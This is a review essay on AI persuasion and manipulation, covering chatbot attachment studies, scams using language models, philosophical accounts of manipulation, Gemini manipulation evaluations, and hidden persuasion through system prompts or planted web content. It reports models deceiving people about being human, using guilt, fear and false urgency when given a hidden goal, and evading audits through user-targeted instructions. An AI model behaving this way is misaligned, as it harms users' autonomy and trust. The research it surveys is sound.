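*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, examined how such attachment develops. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took an interest in the user,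 while the coldest was formal and distant. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

On 100-point scales, users of the warm versions felt 10.3 points better understood than users of the cold ones and were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They also relied on the chatbot more (by 2.7 points), were more comfortable disclosing personal information (2.5 points) and wanted future AI companionship more (5.8 points). At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but users of the warm versions were no more likely to do so on average.

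A moderately warm version of the chatbot produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting from the chatbot grew over the same month. By comparing each person's trends, the researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group.

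The model's memory of the user had little effect on attachment, though people clearly noticed it. Warm versions without memory still seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones. So if a model can seem attentive without personal data, the data may contribute little to a relationship, much as they contribute little to an argument.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment but did not test whether attached users were easier to deceive. Their measure of reliance comes closest to testing this, because it includes acting on the chatbot's advice. Reliance rose only slightly with warmth, but was 8.6 points higher when people discussed personal matters than when they discussed politics.

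Criminals have long exploited people by building relationships with them. In a romance-baiting scam, an operator spends weeks becoming a victim's friend or partner online, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by typing from scripts.

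All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for a model, and senior staff handled the final stage, getting the money, themselves. Gressel and colleagues expect the earlier stages to become fully automated.

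Researchers also tested whether AI could build trust without human help. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a model and the other was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' approach. At the end, the volunteers trusted the model significantly more, and one described its company as "almost addictive". When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human.

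With so few volunteers, that is a difference between about ten people and four. The partners also recommended different apps, and the human lacked a professional scammer's months of practice. The experiment did not vary trust separately, so the model may have got more people to comply because it was better at asking or had talked to them more. The experiment did show that a model can deceive people about being human for a week and then get some of them to do as it asks. Any claim that their attachment would also have led them to believe a false investment story, or to part with their savings, is an inference from what human scammers achieve.

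### Small effects in politics and large ones in fraud

Tailoring a message to its recipient helps a phishing email more than a political chatbot. Most people can see that a generic phishing email has nothing to do with them, whereas a generic chatbot already answers each person's objections with a stream of facts. Personal details also matter more in the email. Being a nurse is hardly a reason for a woman to support a tax rise, but an email that mentions her ward and her manager seems to come from a colleague.

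A small average effect can also be more useful to a fraudster than to a political campaign. If the 0.43 points in the *Science* experiments came from one person in a hundred moving by 43 points, the effect would make little difference to a campaign. A fraudster could still profit, because the money from one victim can cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails, and tailoring raises the click rate from 4.1% to 10.0%, as in the field test. That means 590 more clicks for about $300. The test did not measure losses, but if we assume for illustration that one in 200 of those extra clicks led to a loss of $10,000, tailoring would bring in almost $30,000, even though nine in ten recipients did not click.

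Fraudsters also choose whom to keep talking to. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that operators ask early on about a person's job, family and investments, then drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts. The average effect measured in a political experiment includes all such people.

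## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A man who writes to a nurse every evening so that he can sell her a fake investment is clearly manipulating her. A campaign bot that gives her thirty facts about a tax rise is harder to classify. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuaders give people reasons they can inspect, while manipulators deceive them. This distinction fits the investment scam, but not an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, in which a husband tells his wife to eat the food he cooked or he will hurt himself. He isn't deceiving her, yet most people would call him manipulative.

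### Four accounts

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message nobody notices makes people want a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation entirely, the definition excludes almost everything people call manipulation, because the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. Widening it to cover every influence other than rational argument would make it include graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for an interview.

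Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. These standards include having true beliefs, feeling emotions that suit the situation, and attending to what matters for the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and provoking unwarranted jealousy.

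Peer pressure is the main counterexample to the view that manipulation works through a mistake. In another of Klenk's cases, a student who hates drinking joins in because he needs his cheap room in a fraternity house. He isn't mistaken about the drink, the room or his housemates. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure also works through a mistake, because it gets people to act against their better judgement. But the student may reasonably think that a few unpleasant evenings are worth the low rent.

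Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's original version, the standards are the manipulator's own, so someone who sincerely believes in chemtrails is not manipulating her neighbours when she frightens them about chemtrails. She would be manipulating them if the standards were objective. A chatbot may have no standards of its own, in which case the original version could not be applied to it.

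Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". A surgeon who uses this effect influences patients without their noticing. However, nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation.

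Klenk's own account is based on how the influencer chose the method. A persuader wants the hearer to change her mind because she sees reasons to, while a manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows her any reasons. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the hearer. The nagging teenager, the husband and the fraternity would all have used the same method anyway.

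Klenk accepts that a politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment, but cares only about winning, is manipulating them, even though they may understand the arguments perfectly. By the same reasoning, a barrister who argues soundly only because sound arguments win cases is manipulating the jury. That seems too harsh, since the barrister has given the jurors exactly what they needed to decide.

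### Indifference and bullshit

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit" describes language models' errors better than "lies" or "hallucinations", because the models are built to produce text that looks human, without regard for its truth. They argue that the term applies even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone about what it is doing.

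The main reply to the claim that chatbots produce bullshit is that it describes a model's first stage of training better than the finished product. Developers can reward accuracy in post-training, and users can ask for it. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims in support of conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate, and a system whose output had no connection with the truth could not have responded that way. But it invented evidence when its instructions allowed it to, so it does not always use its ability to track the truth. Whether a chatbot produces bullshit therefore depends partly on what its developer and operator ask of it.

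On Klenk's account, a chatbot could also manipulate without bullshitting. It would be manipulating if it checked every statement carefully but chose among the true ones purely by their effect on the hearer.

### Manipulation without intent

People can manipulate others without planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means.

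Software can produce a similar pattern. The reward model in the *Science* experiments, for example, selected drafts only for their predicted effect on opinion, regardless of whether they gave good reasons. It could therefore select drafts that worked by frightening or flattering people, even if the researchers did not intend this.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Others would keep it and say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that it exerts "manipulation-like" influence. Another option is to look for intent in the people involved. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the intentions of the designer, the product and the user as possible substitutes, along with foreseeable harm, as in negligence. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains the indifference view in terms of function, on which a website's design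 can serve to steer visitors even if no individual intended it to.

The functional approach suits AI best because it depends on how the developer trained the model and how the model selects its replies, rather than on the model's mind. It doesn't excuse anyone, since a company that rewards a chatbot for sales and never checks how it achieves them is reckless in Baron's sense.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the problem into four criteria:

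- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. For example, people who rate answers may prefer an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong. A system with an incentive may still fail to act on it.
- **Intent.** A system has intent if researchers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.
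- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.
- **Harm.** One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. To apply this, researchers have to estimate how people would have changed anyway and decide which changes are bad.

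Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into a final definition, but they think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they do not. The parents of the nagging teenager fit neither description, since they do not welcome the nagging but are still free to refuse.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

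*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by Google DeepMind researchers and others, defines persuasion and manipulation without mentioning intent. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. A single conversation can contain both, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about his body.

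They also distinguish harm caused by the process of influence from harm caused by its outcome. Suppose a chatbot gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she then develops an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful, but the process is not. If the chatbot had instead used invented statistics to frighten her into a healthier diet and she had thrived, the process would have harmed her autonomy despite the good outcome.

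Process harm is easier to act on before a model's release, because developers can examine what the model does without waiting to see how it affects users. However, treating process harm as harm in itself assumes that manipulation always wrongs its target to some degree. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disagrees, since he counts many harmless ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

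### Four test cases

The accounts agree about Iago. They disagree more about the kinds of influence that AI makes easy:

- **Too many facts.** A chatbot tells the nurse 37 true facts in favour of a tax rise, more than she could check in an evening.
- **Hidden sponsor.** A chatbot says openly that it is an AI arguing against a tax on sugary drinks. It doesn't mention that a drinks company pays for it.
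- **Invented story.** A chatbot tells a man with chest pains that its father died after ignoring the same symptoms, and that he should see a doctor. The advice is right.
- **Pressure.** A chatbot argues with a man who believes that aircraft spray chemicals to control people. It keeps telling him that his daughter must be ashamed of him until he gives up the belief.

| Case | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Hidden influence? | Indifferent to reasons? |
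|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many facts | Not if she weighs them | If they are meant to mislead her about the evidence | If she cannot tell how it selected them | If it chose quantity because quantity works |
| Hidden sponsor | No | If it is meant to seem independent | The arguments are open, but the sponsor's purpose is hidden | Depends on how it chose the arguments |
| Invented story | Only on a loose reading | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
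| Pressure | Only on a loose reading | If the shame is undeserved | No | Yes |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the invented story, even though its conclusion is true. The man believes in a death that never happened, and he cannot easily find out that it was made up. El-Sayed and colleagues would count this as misrepresenting information. The same goes for the invented personal histories on Reddit, however good the accompanying arguments were.

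Whether the hidden sponsor is manipulating the hearer depends largely on what must be hidden from her. She can see that the chatbot is trying to change her mind and can judge its arguments for herself. But if she knew who was paying, she would probably give more thought to what it had left out. Some versions of the hidden-influence account therefore require only that the influencer's intentions be hidden, and on those versions the drinks company is manipulating her.

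The accounts are least definite about the case with too many facts, which matters most for the evidence on AI persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an argument in a language or technical vocabulary the hearer cannot understand is not rational persuasion. The same reasoning could cover facts presented faster than anyone can assess them. A long answer becomes manipulative if the operator relies on the nurse being unable to keep up, or uses true facts to give a misleading picture. Length alone does not make it manipulative, since she can stop and ask questions.

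Pressure isn't hidden, and in this case it leaves the man with a true belief. Most philosophers think manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. Even then, many would say an honest method is better if one is available, as it is here, because conversations based on evidence also reduce conspiracy beliefs. The pressure also gives the man no evidence about aircraft, so somebody else could shame him back into the old belief.

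Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that responsible development requires an adequate concept of manipulation. His indifference account is the most useful of the four for questions about trust in testimony, despite the difficulty with the barrister. The test is whether the persuader would have used the same method if it had given the hearer no good reasons. If a persuader would sound equally sure and equally caring whether the claim was true or false, that manner has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect the hearer's belief in the claim. The jurors can still rely on the barrister's arguments, because they can check them, but they should ignore how convinced she seems.

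In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. One reason to do so is that a single chatbot that is careless about reasons could affect millions of people.

### How researchers measure manipulation

Researchers can assess manipulation as a process, by counting manipulative tactics in what a model writes, or as an outcome, by measuring how people change. Many automated tests only count tactics, often with another model playing the user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured both process and outcome for Google DeepMind, in nine studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

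Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. As in the standard persuasion experiment, they rated their view before and after, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, they read cards that favoured one side.
- In the "non-explicit" condition, they talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
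- In the "explicit" condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants could also act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The table shows the share of participants who changed sides, among those who initially leaned against the option that the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
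|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, and the differences between the two versions could be due to chance. On health, only the AI instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did. The health cards may have been more convincing because they looked like focus group reviews, and safety training may have made the model less engaging to talk to.

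The effects on behaviour were smaller. On policy, about 40% of people signed the petition after talking to the AI instructed to manipulate, compared with 34% after reading the cards. Donations did not differ significantly. In finance, the share who invested their own bonus rose from 52% to 62%. On health, neither version of the AI had a detectable effect on behaviour. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so results from one country may not hold in another.

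To measure the process, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI with only a hidden goal. A goal can therefore be enough to produce such tactics without anyone asking for them. The rates were more than twice as high when a model played the participant, so simulated conversations can misrepresent how a model treats real people.

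People were not clearly more likely to change their minds on policy when the AI gave more than three times as many manipulative replies. Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Shen and colleagues also found no correlation between the manipulative strategies that automated methods detected and how far people's beliefs shifted.

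The count of tactics is uncertain. The judging model labelled 95% of clear examples correctly but matched ordinary people's labels on only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts' labels agreed only slightly with the model's (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with ordinary people's (−0.05). People labelling sentences disagree about borderline manipulation, as do philosophers trying to define it.

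### What a belief-change score leaves out

Suppose two chatbots each raise people's support for a policy by 10 points, one by explaining a sound study and the other by making them ashamed to disagree. Both would get the same score on a measure of how much opinions changed. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of legitimate persuasion. It also can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth, and there was no true answer about the invented funds and supplements in their study. A chatbot that scores zero may still have tried to manipulate someone and failed.

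A better test would have the same system argue for true and false claims. If it shifted people's beliefs equally far in both directions, as happened when Costello and colleagues let models invent evidence, its success would not depend on the truth. The test would still miss cases where someone was pressured into a true belief.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but the answers would mean little if people did not know how the system had influenced them. In the conspiracy experiments, participants whom the AI misled rated its arguments more highly than did participants who heard the truth. Researchers would therefore first need to explain how the system chose its arguments.

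## How much influence reaches people outside experiments

Whether researchers count manipulative tactics or changed minds, they start with people who are already talking to a chatbot. A campaign or a foreign government has to find those people and get them to talk. Its average effect on a population is the product of three numbers:

average effect = share of people reached × share of those who engage × effect on those who engage

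If any of the three is close to zero, the average effect will be small. Most persuasion experiments measure only the effect on those who engage, because researchers pay people to take part.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how much chatbots' persuasion influences people outside experiments in the United States. In a survey experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

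The researchers then ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. If those 73 count as engaged, the rate is 0.88%. An advertisement that reached 130 million adults, roughly half the American total, would then produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds:

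0.5 × 0.0088 × 5 percentage points ≈ 0.02 percentage points

That is about one American adult in 4,500. The figure would double if the chatbot were twice as persuasive or if the advertisement drew twice as many people into conversation. The lasting effect of 5 points could grow at most twentyfold, at which point every conversation would change a mind, but engagement could grow more than a hundredfold. Future influence therefore depends heavily on whether people start discussing politics with chatbots without being paid to.

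### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also compared the cost of chatbots with that of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters persuaded at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from 42 million viewers in a month |
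| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 from 130 million adults |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 from 110,000 users |

The chatbot's assumed effect is 100 times as large as the YouTube advertisement's, but so few people engage with the chatbot that the two persuade about the same share of the people they reach. The advertisement persuades one viewer in 2,000, and the chatbot with the $1 offer persuades about one person in 2,300.

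The estimate that chatbots cost less than advertisements depends on how much of each effect survives outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the advertisements' effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed the whole effect would survive, which they acknowledge could overstate how well chatbots work.

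With their other figures unchanged, the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement is $1 divided by the share of the advertisement's effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives and about $7 if 14% does. Chatbots are therefore cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect. Chatbots should keep a larger share, because someone who has chosen to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But on the experts' median estimate for advertisements, even a chatbot that kept its full effect would cost roughly seven to ten times as much per voter persuaded.

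Simon cites the cost estimates as evidence that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. Generating the chatbot's side of a conversation costs only about 5 cents, but nearly all the rest of the $2.39 to $3.68 total went on getting somebody to talk to it.

The estimates have other weaknesses. A "persuaded voter" is someone who now supports a policy but may not vote differently. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that people may see an AI as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study. However, newer models are more persuasive than the ones Chen and colleagues used, which would lower the chatbots' cost.

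### Influence through an assistant people already use

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay to reach people, because its users come back every day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. Claims that out of place are easy to notice, but a company could make its assistant favour one side more subtly by changing its training or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

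In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the subtler approach. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use an assistant they had built, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant could search the web, hold spoken conversations and import people's preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, participants got used to it through paid tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

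The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used it without them, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

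The assistant had hidden instructions to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

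Even so, only a third of the first group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| Change towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
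|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden effect is small and uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and it is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

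Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The share of people to whom the assistant argued its side at least once was 51 percentage points higher with the hidden instructions. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. If it had reached everyone, the average effect would have doubled but would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

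The hidden argument was much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, against 212 in the open chat. Many people heard it weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation took place minutes before the questions. Among people who had given the assistant an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That figure is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the subgroup afterwards and people ended up in it because of what they talked about.

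Repeating the argument did not seem to make it more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for it heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

A pilot test on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the user is already discussing the subject. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. Some got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others got a balanced version. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later, and the researchers could no longer detect it after nine weeks.

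A company might therefore gain more by slanting its answers to political questions than by bringing up politics. How much it could gain depends on how often people ask such questions. Velez and colleagues argue that these opportunities are rare. They cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

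In the same data, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general. At that rate, someone who held ten conversations a week would have four or five such conversations in eight weeks. Politically engaged people, whose views are hard to change, probably account for a large share of them. Even so, a broad political slant could affect many more conversations than an argument about a single policy. Velez and colleagues point out that it would also be easier for outsiders to detect.

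Users rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated the ordinary assistant, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company could lose customers by offering such a version. During the experiment, people used the persuasive version about as much as the ordinary one, but they were paid for a minimum number of conversations, so their usage is a poor guide to what customers would do.

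The experiment best represents a cautious company pushing one policy through a system prompt. The effect would probably be smaller on a more polarising issue. A bolder company could argue at greater length or train its model to persuade. Participants had also used the assistant for only a month before the hidden persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive material. People who have relied on an assistant for years might trust it more and watch it less closely.

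### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

Outsiders who can't rewrite a company's system prompt can still try to change the text that its chatbot draws on. "Generative engine optimisation" means publishing material in a form that chatbots are likely to use in their answers. Velez and colleagues describe it as a growing concern in politics and suggest that it could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested. They cite a July 2026 New York Times article, "Politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them". The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which has hundreds of little-read websites, also seems to be trying to get its material into chatbots' answers.

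Planted material can reach a chatbot's answers through training or web search. In training, it competes with a vast amount of other text and has no effect until the developer releases a new model. A chatbot that searches the web reads only a few pages per question, so a planted page competes only with other pages on the same subject. The easiest targets are probably questions about subjects that reliable sites have not covered, such as a new rumour about a minor candidate.

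A chatbot can also make a poor source look better than it is. A reader who would distrust an unknown website may believe the same claim from an assistant that has been right about recipes and tax forms. If one operator plants an invented story on five sites and the chatbot finds it there, the chatbot may present it as a story that five sources agree on.

The number of people who hear a planted claim depends on how many people use the chatbot, what share of them ask about the topic, and how often the answers repeat the claim. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, one in 1,000 of them asks about a political candidate, and the chatbot repeats a planted rumour about that candidate in 20% of its answers. Then 2,000 people hear the rumour, and fewer believe it. An audit can measure only the 20%, and its result depends on the questions used. Auditors who mention the rumour in their questions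 will usually find more repetition than auditors who ask what ordinary users ask. Even a rumour with a high repetition rate in an audit can have very little influence if hardly anyone asks about the candidate.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect politics. Asking the same questions every week could reveal a sudden change, whether it came from planted pages or from the company. But it could miss instructions that apply only to certain users. In the experiment on basic income, the assistant argued for the policy with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so an auditor with a new account might have seen neither argument.

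### The 2026 midterms and foreign influence operations

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections could have chatbots text voters first, rather than wait for voters to seek them out. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style and hold conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages. People in the political texting business disagreed about whether the bots would transform campaigning or just add to the messages that voters find annoying.

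CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives the example of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. If conversations with all 1,700 produced a lasting 5-point increase in support among them, the campaign would gain 85 supporters.

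Tadepalli also reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

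The election results are weak evidence about persuasive AI. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points would hide an effect of one point in the other direction. An advertisement made with AI also provides little evidence about the conversations that did so well in experiments, because it cannot answer viewers' objections. The low reply rate is better evidence because it directly measures one of the three factors in the product, though it comes from a single campaign.

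Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on people who used ChatGPT for covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran. In its first report, it scored five operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2, meaning none had gained a real audience. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies.

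A company can report only the operations it detects, and the ones that attract the least suspicion may be the most successful. The five operations also used models that are now more than two years old. Still, operations post fake replies to make up for missing engagement, and a better writing tool does not by itself attract readers.

Tadepalli's more recent example comes from the Midas Project, which found hundreds of false accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Such accounts could also have influence without persuading readers of their arguments, if politicians or journalists mistook them for public opinion.

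### Why some people expect larger effects

Simon thinks that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, and that being persuasive is the "easy" part. Tadepalli adds that experiments attract people who are willing to listen and who may not hold their views strongly. In the experiments, the AI can also write long, coherent paragraphs to a person who treats it as a trusted source by default, whereas a political canvasser has to start talking before the voter shuts the door.

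Linch (2026) partly agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch rates current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention. This rating is lower than the contest with expert debaters would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world.

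Linch also thinks that laboratory tests may understate what AI can do, partly because researchers cannot ethically let it use the most harmful tactics. In ratings by OpenAI contractors, GPT-4o's arguments scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the covert Zurich experiment on Reddit, where the AI invented personal histories, its comments reached the 98th percentile of users. Linch considers the Reddit test more realistic because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie.

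The two percentiles measure different things, however. The contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Reddit users said whether they had reconsidered their view. Those users had also asked to be challenged, so the AI had an engaged audience. Compared with a survey, the experiment is a more realistic test of how a persuader might behave, but not of how hard it is to find someone who will listen.

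In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. Linch counts changing what people think others believe as a form of persuasion. For example, if each general thinks the others support a coup, that belief may lead them all to support it. An experiment that measures one person's opinion after one conversation cannot detect this effect. But Linch acknowledges that businesses that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models at the ordinary rate for office work. If AI were already much better at persuasion than their staff, they would have had a strong reason to move faster, as software companies did.

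Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, expects AI to become extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the person and whoever runs the AI. Binder compares this to a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy or sell shares. Customers benefit from being able to trade when they want to, and the trader keeps a small margin.

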